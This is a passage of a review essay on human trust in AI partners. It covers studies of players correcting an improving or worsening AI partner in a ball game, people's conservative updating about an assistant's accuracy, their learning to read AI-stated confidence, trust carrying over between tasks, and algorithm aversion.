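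In one round of each block, called a matched-error trial, the researchers replaced the random error with a fixed one of about 16 degrees, whichever partner the player had. The suggestion looked plausible, but the paddle would miss the ball unless the player moved it, and nothing on the screen marked the round as different. Any difference in how players responded therefore had to come from earlier rounds.

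These trials had to be rare because they also counted towards the partner's record. With one in each 12-round block, the reliable partner, which would otherwise succeed 80% of the time, succeeds about 73% of the time. With four, it would succeed only 53% of the time. One trial per block also gave the researchers eight comparable measurements per player, spread over the whole game.

### What the players did

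Players caught the ball in 73.8% of rounds overall, rising from 55.9% in the first block to 82.8% in the last. If everyone had always accepted the partner's suggestions, the rate would have been about half in both blocks, because about half of the players had a good partner in each. Most of the improvement therefore came from the players.

Players also revised suggestions often, even with the reliable partner. Revisions became more frequent as the game went on, including in the two groups whose partner never changed. Brockbank and colleagues think this was probably because players were getting better at the task.

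In all four groups, players who misplaced the paddle tended to leave it on the same side of the landing point as their partner's suggestion. Brockbank and colleagues conclude that players combined the suggestion with their own judgement.

Part of the lean may simply come from how players moved the paddle. It started at the suggested position, and they moved it with the arrow keys. If a player expected the ball to land at 100 degrees and the paddle started at 116, moving it only 4 degrees would put its edge over the expected landing point, so a player in a hurry might stop there. Players could show some of the same lean toward a random starting position with no partner involved.

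This can't explain the results of the matched-error trials, where the paddle started equally far from the landing point for everyone. Players with the reliable partner kept the suggested position more often than players with the unreliable or improving partner. When they did move the paddle, they moved it less than the other players, who moved it by close to the full 16 degrees.

### Improving and worsening partners

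The improving and worsening partners went through the same eight levels of accuracy, but on matched-error trials players made smaller corrections to the worsening one. They corrected the improving partner about as much as the unreliable one, while their corrections to the worsening partner were closer in size to those they made to the reliable one. Brockbank and colleagues suggest that players may have given more weight to early rounds, as observers did in the older research on early and late performance, but say this needs further work.

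The evidence for this is weak. Every significant difference the paper reports is either between a changing partner and a constant one or between the two constant ones, not between the improving and worsening partners.

The averages also cover the whole game, so even a judge who gave early rounds no extra weight would rate the worsening partner higher. Suppose a judge starts by expecting success half the time, with a prior worth ten trials, and counts every result equally. Averaged over the 96 rounds, this judge's estimate would be about 54% for the worsening partner and 34% for the improving one, because each estimate relies on past rounds, when the worsening partner was doing better and the improving one worse. A judge who used the error-correction rule with a rate of 0.1, and so gave more weight to recent rounds, would still average about 44% for the worsening partner and 38% for the improving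 one.

The last block would be a better test. By then, the judge who counts every result equally would rate the two partners about the same, at 43% for the worsening one and 39% for the improving one. The judge who favours recent results would rate the improving partner much higher, at 65% compared with 23%. If players still corrected the worsening partner much less then, they would probably be giving extra weight to early rounds. But each player had only one matched-error trial in the last block, so the comparison would be noisy.

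After the game, players estimated how often they had revised their partner's suggestions and how often they would do so in another 96 rounds with the same partner. Players with the worsening partner expected to revise more in future, but players with the improving partner did not expect to revise less, even though its suggestions were now good. Players with either of the two constant partners expected to revise about as often as before, which was reasonable because their partner's ability had not changed.

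Players had seen much more evidence of decline than of improvement, so this result may not mean that they failed to give credit for improvement. By the end of the game, the worsening partner had been succeeding less than half the time for 72 rounds, while the improving partner had been succeeding more than half the time for only 24. The forecasts also don't fit well with the idea that early rounds dominate, because players with the worsening partner stopped expecting it to be as good as it had been at the start.

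Players who expected to revise more also said they trusted their partner less to catch the ball. The correlation was −0.51, meaning each answer accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. Players gave both answers in the same questionnaire at the end of the game, so the correlation is between two opinions and does not show that trust predicted what players did.

### Other experiments with changing partners

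Researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada have run several experiments with an automated aid whose reliability changes over 300 trials. Participants get a recommendation from the aid and decide whether an image contains more blue or more orange, where the ratio between the two is 51 to 49. The aid's reliability either rises from 50% (chance) to 100% or falls from 100% to 50%.

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, found that trust fell both in the group whose aid got worse and in the group whose aid got better. In a further group, whose aid was right 70% of the time at the start, trust rose as the aid improved. The researchers conclude that trust has difficulty recovering once people have used a very unreliable system.

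Participants in those experiments never learned whether their answers were right, so they may not have noticed the improvement. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025) reports an experiment in which 80 people were given the correct answer after every trial. Those who started with the reliable aid reported more trust throughout, and trust did not follow the aid's reliability in either group. This is better evidence for a lasting first impression than the ball game, because the difference persisted after the groups swapped aids.

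*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) found that people were much more sensitive to change. It reanalysed three experiments in which people identified ships with the help of an automated adviser. After each ship, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the probability that the adviser would be right next time. In some conditions, the adviser's reliability changed several times without warning. Participants' estimates followed these changes with a delay, and the latest result had a large effect on them.

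The model that fitted best overall combines two error-correction rules. On average, the slow rule changes its estimate by 1% to 4% of each prediction error, and the fast rule by 11% to 44%. In this model, a person normally uses the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two are far enough apart. Someone who judges this way can hold a steady opinion of a partner and still react sharply to a sudden run of failures. A Bayesian model that assumed the adviser's ability never changed fitted best for very few participants.

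The experiments may disagree because they asked different kinds of question. Holland and Neyedli had people rate their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated system", while Strickland and colleagues analysed predictions about the next answer. People may form a general attitude to a system early and keep it, while continuing to adjust what they expect from it in the next few minutes. If so, first impressions in the ball game should affect the trust rating at the end more than they affect the corrections during play, because a decision to move the paddle is closer to a prediction about the next round.

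### Trust or practice?

The ball game has no condition in which people play alone, and Brockbank and colleagues themselves call for one. Without it, there is no way to know how good the players were on their own or whether some groups became better than others.

The groups may have had different amounts of practice at judging where the ball would land. A player whose partner is wrong four times out of five has to work this out in most rounds, while a player with a good partner can often leave the paddle alone. The players with the unreliable partner may therefore have corrected the matched errors more fully because they had become better at judging the ball, whatever they thought of their partner.

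This effect could be large. Under the precision rule, a player whose own judgements have a spread of 20 degrees should give the reliable partner a weight of 0.80, and so move the paddle about 3 degrees on average on a matched-error trial. If practice reduces the player's spread to 12 degrees, the weight drops to 0.59 and the average movement rises to almost 7 degrees, even though the player's opinion of the partner has not changed.

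Practice could also explain the difference between the improving and worsening partners. Players with the improving partner had to manage alone from the first round, so they would have learned the ball's behaviour early and had that skill for the rest of the game. Players with the worsening partner had less reason to learn it until later.

Help from AI can improve or worsen how people perform later without it. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) describes one study in which people wrote better on their own after practising with AI support, and another in which trainees repeated an AI system's systematic bias in later unaided decisions. In the ball game, a good partner's help could have either taught players where to aim or spared them from having to learn.

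Brockbank and colleagues treat a correction of 16 degrees as optimal on matched-error trials, but a player could only choose it reliably by knowing where the ball would land. Without that knowledge, a player can earn more points overall by accepting all of the reliable partner's suggestions, including the bad one. A player whose own spread is 20 degrees would catch about 48% of balls alone, or 5.7 in a block of 12. If the same player accepted every suggestion from the reliable partner, they would miss the ball on the matched-error trial but catch about 80% of the others, for a total of 8.8.

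Under the precision rule, the same player should move the paddle about 3 degrees from the reliable partner's suggestion and about 14 from the unreliable one's, so the smaller corrections to good partners are not a sign of gullibility. Researchers would need to measure each player's own accuracy to know whether people trusted their partners too much, too little or the right amount.

### Conditions that would separate the explanations

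A group with no partner would show how quickly people learn the ball's behaviour by themselves, but not how skilled the players in the other groups had become. To measure that skill, a researcher could include a few rounds in every block in which the partner makes no suggestion and the paddle starts in a random place. If players with good and poor partners were equally accurate in these rounds, differences in practice could not explain their behaviour on matched-error trials.

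Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed data from a study of chess players in which the quality of the AI's advice dropped partway through. The share of good final moves fell from about 70% to 21%, then partly recovered to 33%. Measuring unaided play showed that it had not changed, so the fall came from how people used the advice and not from a loss of skill.

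Players could instead place the paddle before they see the suggestion and then be allowed to change it. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) used this method with the blue and orange images. First answers were about equally accurate in the two groups, while final answers became more accurate as the aid improved and less accurate as it got worse. When people disagreed with the aid, they tended to switch to its answer more often over time in one group and less often in the other. Neither trend was significant by itself, but the difference between them was. However, people may discount advice more with this method because they have already committed to an answer.

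An even cleaner test would give the same player two partners, one good and one poor, who take turns at random. The player brings the same skill to both, so if they correct a 16-degree error less when it comes from the good partner, practice can't be the reason. Another version would replace the partner near the end of the game with a new one whose suggestions are of the same quality. Players' corrections should then change if they depend on the old partner's reputation, and stay the same if they depend on the players' own skill.

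The researchers could also add rounds in which every partner's suggestion is exactly right, because practice and distrust would have opposite effects there. A skilled player would recognize the good suggestion and leave it, while a player who distrusts the partner would be more likely to move the paddle and perhaps miss.

A test of whether players give extra weight to early rounds should end with a long period in which both changing partners have the same, constant level of ability. A player who is only slow to update would gradually come to treat them alike. A lasting preference for the partner that started well would be evidence that first impressions have an effect.

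### Different measures of the same partner

Even a perfect study design might not reveal a single opinion of the partner, because people's stated and unstated impressions can differ. *Judging Robot Ability* (Surdel, Bigman and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 2,660 participants, who learned about a robot's ability by playing noughts and crosses against it in a virtual room. Participants then rated the robot's competence, which provided a measure of their explicit impressions.

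To measure implicit impressions, the researchers showed participants a picture of the robot and then had them judge an unrelated image. Reactions to the first picture tend to influence judgement of the second, so the task can detect an impression without a direct question about the robot.

Explicit and implicit impressions of the robot differed in two ways. A single odd move could affect what people said about the robot, but implicit impressions responded to unexpected behaviour only when it was fairly common. Once people had formed a strong impression, their explicit ratings gave too much weight to signs of competence, a bias that implicit impressions did not show.

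This bias in explicit ratings is the opposite of what the ball game seems to show. It should help an improving partner, because people would give too much weight to its new successes. However, the robot was an opponent, and people may remember an opponent's skilful move better because it makes them lose a game. Participants also played only a few rounds. In the fifth and sixth studies, they gave their impressions after three rounds and again after another three, so they had far less evidence than players of the ball game.

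It is unclear whether players rely on explicit or implicit impressions of their partner when they move the paddle. A player who stops to think about the partner's last mistake may be using an explicit judgement, while one who has settled into a rhythm may be using a more implicit one. If implicit impressions guide most corrections, a single matched error should do little to change how players treat the partner afterwards.

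People's ratings of an artificial partner can also be more or less accurate than their reliance on it. In the 2024 experiment by Holland and colleagues, participants adjusted their reliance to the aid's reliability, but their stated trust stayed flat. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants without feedback relied on good and bad advisers equally, but their ratings showed some awareness of the difference. A researcher who recorded only ratings in the first study, or only reliance in the second, would have missed that participants responded to how good the aid or adviser was.

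### Watching an agent learn

People might fail to credit a partner's improvement because they do not notice it, or because they notice it but do not act on it. One study suggests that people can notice improvement under favourable conditions. In *Can you see how I learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed people videos of agents at the beginning, middle and end of training. The agents used reinforcement learning, which means they tried actions and learned from the resulting rewards. The observers could not influence what the agents did.

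In the larger of two experiments, 34 people watched videos of a cleaning robot finding its way through a room and a robot arm pushing a box of medicine across a table. After each video, they estimated how much of the task the robot had learned. Their estimates rose over time for both robots. They also rated the cleaning robot as learning faster at first and the arm as learning faster later, which matched the robots' actual progress.

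Observers were less accurate about how the robots learned. Their explanations covered the robot's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. Many described it as a deliberate planner. One thought it had divided the room into quadrants and worked through them. An observer in the earlier experiment thought an agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its rewards did not include safety. Only eight of the 1,105 statements explicitly described machine learning. Hilpert and colleagues warn that such mistaken ideas could lead people to give a learning robot unhelpful feedback.

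A wrong theory of how an agent learns could affect people's trust in it even when they see its progress correctly. Someone who thinks the agent has understood the task may expect it to cope with a new room, while someone who thinks it has memorised a route would not. In the ball game, a player would have good reason to expect the partner's success to continue if they believed it had worked out how the ball moves, but not if they saw only a run of lucky guesses.

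The observers had advantages over the players. They had an introduction to reinforcement learning, knew that the robot was being trained, and gave an estimate after every stage. They could also give the robot their full attention, while players also had to catch a ball. Brockbank and colleagues do not mention telling players that their partner might learn, so a simple next step would be to tell half of them and see whether that half relies more on the improving partner.

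Expectation may also have influenced the observers' estimates, since people who know they are watching a robot learn will expect the later videos to look better. But the observers could tell which robot was learning faster at each stage, which suggests that they were also responding to the robots' behaviour. Playing the videos in reverse order, or including a robot that never improved, would show more clearly how much expectation mattered.

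## How quickly do people revise their view of an AI system's competence?

People need time to learn how capable a system is, even when its ability never changes. Biswas and colleagues compared the pace of this learning with the Bayesian benchmark in an experiment where 240 people used a simulated AI assistant to spot grammar errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures.

The researchers scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the picture questions. Each person did ten trials of each task, for 7,200 trials in all, and the order of the tasks varied between people. After every trial, participants saw the correct answer and the assistant's, even if they had chosen to answer themselves. They then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

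### Half the ideal rate

People's beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the benchmark implied. The researchers measured this with a slope relating actual changes in belief to ideal ones, where 1 means ideal updating and 0 means no learning. The slope was between 0.47 and 0.52, depending on how they handled people whose answers made no sense under the model.

Suppose someone expects the assistant to be right 70% of the time, with a prior worth ten imagined trials, then sees it answer three of ten grammar questions correctly. An ideal judge would lower their estimate to 50%. A person who moved half as far would finish at 60%. If the assistant's real accuracy is 30%, this person is 30 points too optimistic. The strong prior accounts for 20 of those points, and conservative updating for the other 10.

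The benchmark also rests on people's own predictions of how they would react to a correct or an incorrect answer, so a slope of one half means they moved about half as far as those predictions implied. They may have exaggerated the predictions, since being asked about two opposite outcomes encourages people to give two clearly different numbers. If someone's answers implied a prior worth 10 trials but their real prior was worth 21, they would seem to update at half the ideal rate on the first trial even if they reasoned perfectly. The researchers tried several values for the strength of the prior, but only where people's answers were unusable, so their checks do not rule out this possibility.

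### Most reported beliefs did not move

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that the average slope of one half came more from people usually making no adjustment and occasionally making a large one than from everyone making small adjustments. After feedback, 67.3% of reported beliefs did not change at all, and 76.4% changed by less than five points.

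The slope was 0.494 across all the reports. It rose to 0.682 when the researchers left out the tasks in which "no change" was the best description of a person's reports, and to 0.949 when they kept only the individual reports that showed a change.

That last figure is close to 1, but it leaves out the reports that stayed the same, so it does not show that people's underlying judgments are near-Bayesian. An ideal judge responds to every result, if only slightly. A standard Bayesian model fitted to people's reports predicted that about 5% would stay the same, whereas about 67% did.

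How people report their beliefs can also inflate the slope. Suppose the person who starts at 70% with a prior worth ten trials always moves their private belief half as far as they should, and reports it to the nearest 10%. The assistant then fails four times in a row.

| | Ideal estimate | Private belief | Reported belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70 |
| After 1 failure | 63.6 | 66.8 | 70 |
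| After 2 failures | 58.3 | 64.2 | 60 |
| After 3 failures | 53.8 | 61.9 | 60 |
| After 4 failures | 50.0 | 60.0 | 60 |

Over the four trials, the person's report falls by 10 points and the ideal estimate by 20, which correctly suggests that this person learns at half the ideal rate. But the whole 10-point drop happens on one trial, where the ideal change is 5.3 points. A researcher who looked at that trial alone would conclude that the person overreacts.

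Rounding probably does not explain everything. Some people never changed their report within a task in any of the 30 trials. They started about as far from the assistant's real accuracy as everyone else, and the results they saw were just as surprising. By the end of a task they were still 29.5 points off on average, while the others had improved to 21.1. If these people had been learning but rounding their reports, some of those reports should eventually have changed. They may still have learned something without bothering to report it.

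The researchers also compared 13 models that could generate a person's whole series of reports in a task. Across 656 series, "no change" fitted best in 233, and a model in which people learn at different rates from good and bad news fitted best in 171. The standard Bayesian model fitted best in 6. These labels are rough, because ten trials are too few to identify a model reliably. When the researchers simulated people who followed a known model, their method correctly identified "no change" 60% of the time, the good-and-bad-news model 40% of the time, and some others 4% of the time.

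People's choices could help show whether their beliefs change when their reports do not. If someone keeps reporting 70% but delegates less after each failure, their belief has probably fallen. Paying people for accurate forecasts would also give them a reason to report small changes.

### Beliefs and reliance

In the original experiment, people were more likely to let the assistant answer when they thought it was accurate. The estimated odds of delegating were about three times as high for someone who gave the assistant a 90% chance of being right as for someone who gave it 30%. With that belief held constant, people who were more confident in their own ability delegated less.

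At the same stated belief, the odds of delegating were about three times as high for picture questions as for grammar questions, so belief was not the only influence. The researchers also did not change beliefs directly, so the link between belief and delegation could partly reflect something else, such as a general liking for automation.

An experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) comes closer to testing cause and effect, because only some participants received information about the AI's accuracy. When the AI's recommendation was "over 21", it was right 73.3% of the time. People with the information estimated 70.9% on average, and people without it estimated 65.1%. Yet both groups moved towards the AI's recommendations by about the same amount.

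The difference in beliefs was small, so this result may not contradict the idea that reliance follows belief. Based on the estimate from Biswas and colleagues, a six-point gap would raise the odds of delegating by only about 11%, which an experiment could easily miss. A better test would give people information that changed their beliefs by 30 points or more.

### Learning what stated confidence is worth

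So far the person has only had to learn the assistant's overall accuracy. Many AI systems also state how confident they are in each answer, and a person who knows how well that confidence predicts correctness can use it to decide which answers to accept. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn this relationship from experience.

Two hundred participants watched coloured dots move for one second. An AI then said which colour had the most dots and how confident it was, and participants judged whether it was right. They got immediate feedback and earned one cent for each correct judgement. Looking harder did not help, because the colours had equal numbers of dots. Forming a general opinion of the AI did not help either, because it was right half the time. The only useful clue was the AI's stated confidence.

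The researchers assigned each participant to one of four versions of the AI. In the table, typical confidence is the middle of the range from which the researchers drew the AI's confidence, and accuracy is the share of trials on which participants judged the AI correctly.

| Version of the AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
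|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants adapted to an overconfident or underconfident AI about as well as to the standard one. With the overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end. The reversed AI was much harder to adapt to, and people began below chance because they trusted its confidence.

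Li and Steyvers described this learning with a model in which people translate the AI's stated confidence, c, into their own estimate of the chance that it is right, v:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Both sides use log-odds, a scale on which 50% is zero, higher probabilities are positive and lower ones are negative. Baseline trust, b, raises or lowers the estimate whatever confidence the AI states. Confidence sensitivity, w, is how much the estimate depends on that stated confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the AI's confidence at face value. Someone with w = 0 ignores it, and someone with a negative w treats high confidence as a sign of error.

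On average, participants started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they gave the AI a 65% chance of being right when it was 50% confident and about an 89% chance when it was 90% confident.

Both quantities then change by a version of the error-correction rule, in which the surprise is the outcome minus v. Baseline trust changes by a learning rate times the surprise. Confidence sensitivity changes by its own learning rate times the surprise, times the log-odds of the stated confidence. An answer given with 50% confidence leaves confidence sensitivity unchanged, because its log-odds are zero.

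For example, suppose the average participant sees the overconfident AI make a mistake at 90% confidence. With the average learning rates for that group, b falls from 0.60 to 0.19 and w from 0.69 to 0.59. The next time the AI is 90% confident, the participant gives it an 82% chance of being right instead of 89%.

By the end, average baseline trust in the overconfident AI had fallen to −1.9, while confidence sensitivity had risen to about 2.8. With those values, a person would expect the AI to be right more often than not when its confidence exceeded about 66%. The best cut-off was about 75%, so people had corrected for most of the overconfidence.

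With the reversed AI, 44% of participants failed to learn, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Li and Steyvers defined failure as judging no more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly. People who learned ended with an average confidence sensitivity of −2.15, so they had reversed their original assumption that high confidence was a good sign. Those who failed to learn ended at 0.01, so on average they had dropped that assumption without reversing it.

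Li and Steyvers attribute the difference to learning rates, because successful learners revised their confidence sensitivity much faster, especially after the AI was wrong. This explanation nearly restates the result, since the researchers had divided people by how well they had learned, and nobody could do well with the reversed AI without changing w. It is unclear why some people changed it and others did not. Those who did not may not have considered that confidence could work backwards, or they may have suspected it and needed more than 50 trials to be sure.

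These participants seem to have learned faster than those of Biswas and colleagues, but the experiments differ too much to compare directly. Participants in the confidence experiment had five times as many trials per task, and the AI's confidence was such a strong clue that someone who knew how to use it could have judged 97% of answers correctly. They also gave yes-or-no judgements, which can flip when a belief moves from 51% to 49%. Li and Steyvers did not calculate how fast an ideal learner would have improved, so their results do not show whether people updated conservatively.

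They also did not test whether people would apply what they had learned about the AI's confidence to a different task.

### Does trust carry over to a new task?

Biswas and colleagues found that people's beliefs about an AI system's competence carry over from one task to the next. A belief that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next. Part of this link may only reflect differences between people. Starting beliefs were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. Someone who trusts machines more will give higher numbers in every task, even if nothing they see in one task affects their view in the next.

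One way around this is to compare each person only with themselves. When the researchers did this, the link shrank to 0.4 points for every 10 and was no longer statistically significant. This estimate is probably too low, because each person moved to a new task only twice. If someone happens to start the second task with a high opinion of the AI's competence, they will probably also finish it with a high opinion. Their opinion at the start of the third task then tends to look low by comparison, even if trust does carry over.

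The assistant's actual accuracy is a better guide, because the researchers randomized the task order. People started the next task about 5 points higher after the task with 90% accuracy than after the one with 30%. Experience therefore seems to carry over, but the effect is small next to the 60-point difference in accuracy. The 5-point figure may understate the total effect, since by the third task everyone had seen the assistant do both of the others. Each task also always had the same accuracy, so people may have responded to how hard they thought the grammar task was as well as to how badly the assistant did it.

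People's trust in an agent also varies by task. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used one AI agent for five tasks. They trusted it least when it drafted emails, and this was also the task in which they most wanted to approve its actions first. They may have been cautious more because a mistaken email could do harm than because they doubted the agent's competence.

### When carrying trust over is sensible

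Biswas and colleagues call the carry-over irrational because they assume that a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task. This assumption is correct only if a system's performance in one task provides no information about its performance in another.

Suppose a person is equally unsure about a system's ability at tasks A and B, and thinks that the two abilities have a correlation of r. If they have seen the system do only task A, then under a standard model their estimates should follow the rule

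change in estimate for B = r × change in estimate for A

If a bad experience lowers the estimate for A from 70% to 50%, and r is 0.4, the estimate for B should fall by 8 points, from 70% to 62%. It should stay at 70% if r is 0 and fall to 50% if r is 1. A carry-over of 3 to 4 points for every 10 could therefore be ideal for someone who believed r was between 0.3 and 0.4.

In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) built a model of trust on this principle. They first had 32 people watch a household robot succeed or fail at two tasks, such as picking up a bottle or moving to the door. Before and after watching, participants rated how much they trusted the robot to do three other tasks. The researchers then repeated the procedure with a simulated self-driving car.

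Trust changed most for tasks like the ones people had seen, but it also changed somewhat for different kinds of task. People who saw the car succeed at a hard task expected it to manage easier ones, but seeing it succeed at an easy task did less to raise their trust in it on harder ones. This makes sense, because a car that can merge into busy traffic can probably merge into an empty lane.

The model places tasks on a kind of map, with tasks that people see as similar close together. A success on one task raises expected performance most for nearby tasks and less for distant ones. The model also sets a lower initial expected performance for tasks that seem hard, which lets it reproduce the effect of difficulty. It predicted people's trust in tasks that were new to the model better than older models that gave each person a single level of trust.

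However, the researchers fitted the map to people's trust ratings, not to the robots' actual abilities. The model therefore shows that people generalise in an orderly way, as a Bayesian might, but it doesn't show that they are right about which skills go together.

### How closely AI skills go together

AI models that do well on one benchmark, a standard test taken by many models, tend to do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single underlying dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores among leading models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a figure of 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Two earlier studies, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found that scores on different tests had average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

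If these correlations applied to the tasks in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people should have carried over more of what they learned, not less.

But some skills are much less closely related. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge, although some of its correlations came from as few as five models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that one overall score predicts a model's results well, but that some models specialise and are, for example, strong at coding and weak at vision.

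Benchmark correlations show that a model that does better than other models on one task usually does better than them on another, but they don't imply that it will get the same percentage right on both. A system could get 30% of very hard grammar questions and 90% of easy picture questions right, and still be the best available at each. After seeing a good result, a user can sensibly expect the system to do better on the next task than they would otherwise have expected for a task of that difficulty.

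The useful correlation also depends on what the user already knows. Much of it comes from differences between strong and weak models, so a user can learn a lot from one task if they have no idea how an assistant ranks, but less if they already know it is a leading model.

### When people generalise too far

Some direct evidence suggests that people expect too much consistency from AI. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated how many questions another person or an AI had got right. The researchers matched the AI's accuracy on each topic to that of the human it replaced.

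People thought an AI's abilities in different topics were more closely related than a person's, even after they saw its scores. In one condition, the AI was weak overall but much better at mathematics and video games than at the other topics. After the first round, people lowered their estimates for all four topics, even though they had already underestimated the AI at mathematics and video games.

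People who expected this AI's skills to go together were clearly mistaken. But the researchers had built it from several language models, choosing one for each topic to match the human scores, so its strengths and weaknesses followed a human pattern. The same expectation could be right about most real systems.

People also make assumptions about which tasks are difficult for a machine. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, had participants predict whether ChatGPT 3.5, a much older system than today's, would solve particular mathematics problems. Its success was unrelated to how hard people found the problems. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems people found harder, and they lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem than a hard one.

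This assumption can last through a lot of experience. In another experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to use humans for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. When the AI had a name and other humanlike features, 55% of participants chose this policy at the end, and 34% gave every problem to the AI. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% chose the best policy and 15% gave every problem to the AI. The humanlike features seem to have encouraged people to assume that an AI better at hard problems must also be better at easy ones.

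Such mistakes can make a better system less useful. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) gives an example of two models, one of which is more accurate on every question. The more accurate model can still produce worse results in use if its successes lead people to rely on it for questions it gets wrong.

### Telling error from sensible generalisation

To decide whether a person has carried over too much trust, a researcher would need three numbers that no experiment described here measured together.

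A researcher could measure how strongly a person believes that an assistant's skills at grammar and travel planning are correlated. Before the person starts, the researcher could ask how well they would expect the assistant to do at travel planning if it had got 30% of the grammar questions right, and then if it had got 90% right. The bigger the difference between the two answers, the stronger the correlation the person believes in.

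The researcher also needs the true correlation between performance on the first task and performance on the second, measured across the systems that the person might plausibly be using. To measure how much people actually carry over from one task to the other, the researcher has to randomly give some people an assistant that does the first task well and others one that does it badly. The second task should be the same for everyone.

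If people carry over more than their own assumptions imply, they are reasoning badly. If they carry over what their assumptions imply but the true correlation is lower than they assume, they are reasoning well from a false belief, and accurate information about the system should help. If their assumptions also match the true correlation, the carry-over is sensible, even for someone whose assistant is an exception.

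The experiment also needs a group that switches to an unrelated assistant for the second task. Any carry-over in this group must come from a change in mood or in people's opinion of AI in general. Only the additional carry-over among people who keep the same assistant reflects what they learned about that assistant.

A researcher could also control the true correlation between assistants' skills at two tasks. Participants would meet a series of simulated assistants, each of which does both tasks. For half of the participants, assistants that are good at one task would usually be good at the other, while for the rest the two skills would be unrelated. With each new assistant, sensible participants in the first group would learn to rely more on performance at one task when judging skill at the other, and those in the second group would learn to stop doing this. If both groups kept generalizing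 to the same degree, people would be applying a fixed habit regardless of the evidence.

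## Are machines forgiven for mistakes as people are?

People lower their estimate of an AI system's competence when they see it fail, as they would with a person. Algorithm aversion, as described in *To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021), is the idea that people trust and use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake than they would a person who had made one. Experiments have mostly confirmed that people turn away from machines that make mistakes, but the evidence that they would have forgiven a human is much weaker.

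### The original claim

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which people chose whose forecasts would determine their pay. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted business students' class rank on a scale from 0 to 100. Some first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were. Others saw a statistical model's results, both sets of results, or neither. Everyone then chose between their own forecasts and the model's for ten more students, and earned $1 for each forecast within five points of the student's actual rank.

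People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it do better than they did. Rejecting it made their answers less accurate, because the model did better than people in every study. When the task was to rank US states by number of airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

Some loss of confidence was reasonable. In the first study, the model would have earned people an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, which means it came within five points only about 18% of the time, compared with about 14% for people. Over 15 practice forecasts, that is 2.7 successes versus 2.1, a difference too small to notice reliably by counting. But the model's advantage in the airline task was easy to see, and people still avoided it.

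The comparison with humans is less convincing. Four studies varied which forecasts people saw. Seeing the model's forecasts lowered confidence in the model in all four, while seeing the human's forecasts lowered confidence in the human in only one. However, in three of the studies the "human" was the participant, and people may forgive themselves more easily than they forgive others. In the fourth, the human was a stranger, and confidence fell by about 0.4 points for the model and 0.2 for the stranger on a five-point scale.

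People also started with more confidence in the model, and an ideal judge loses more confidence after a failure when expectations are higher. If the judge's prior carries the weight of ten trials, one failure lowers an estimate of 90% by 8.2 percentage points and an estimate of 70% by 6.4. A slightly larger fall for the machine is therefore evidence of a double standard only if researchers have measured what people expected.

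In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Players in the ball game can always move the paddle, so they have less reason to reject a partner outright.

### Later tests and limits

*Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, 2025) reports two studies with 1,199 participants. People judged an algorithm's errors more harshly than identical human errors when they were told that humans normally made that kind of decision. Tariq proposes telling people that algorithms normally make it. If that works, part of the penalty is for departing from custom and has little to do with competence.

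The kind of mistake may matter more than who makes it. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman studied "blatant" mistakes, which even people with little expertise can confidently recognise. In two of their four experiments, one with a predictive model and one with a language model, people avoided the algorithm more after blatant mistakes than after mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot. People avoided another person who made a blatant mistake much as they avoided the algorithm.

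AI systems sometimes fail at things that people find easy, so a machine that is as accurate overall as a human expert could make more mistakes that a layperson notices. This could explain why machines seem to lose trust faster in everyday use, even if people judge them by the same standard as humans.

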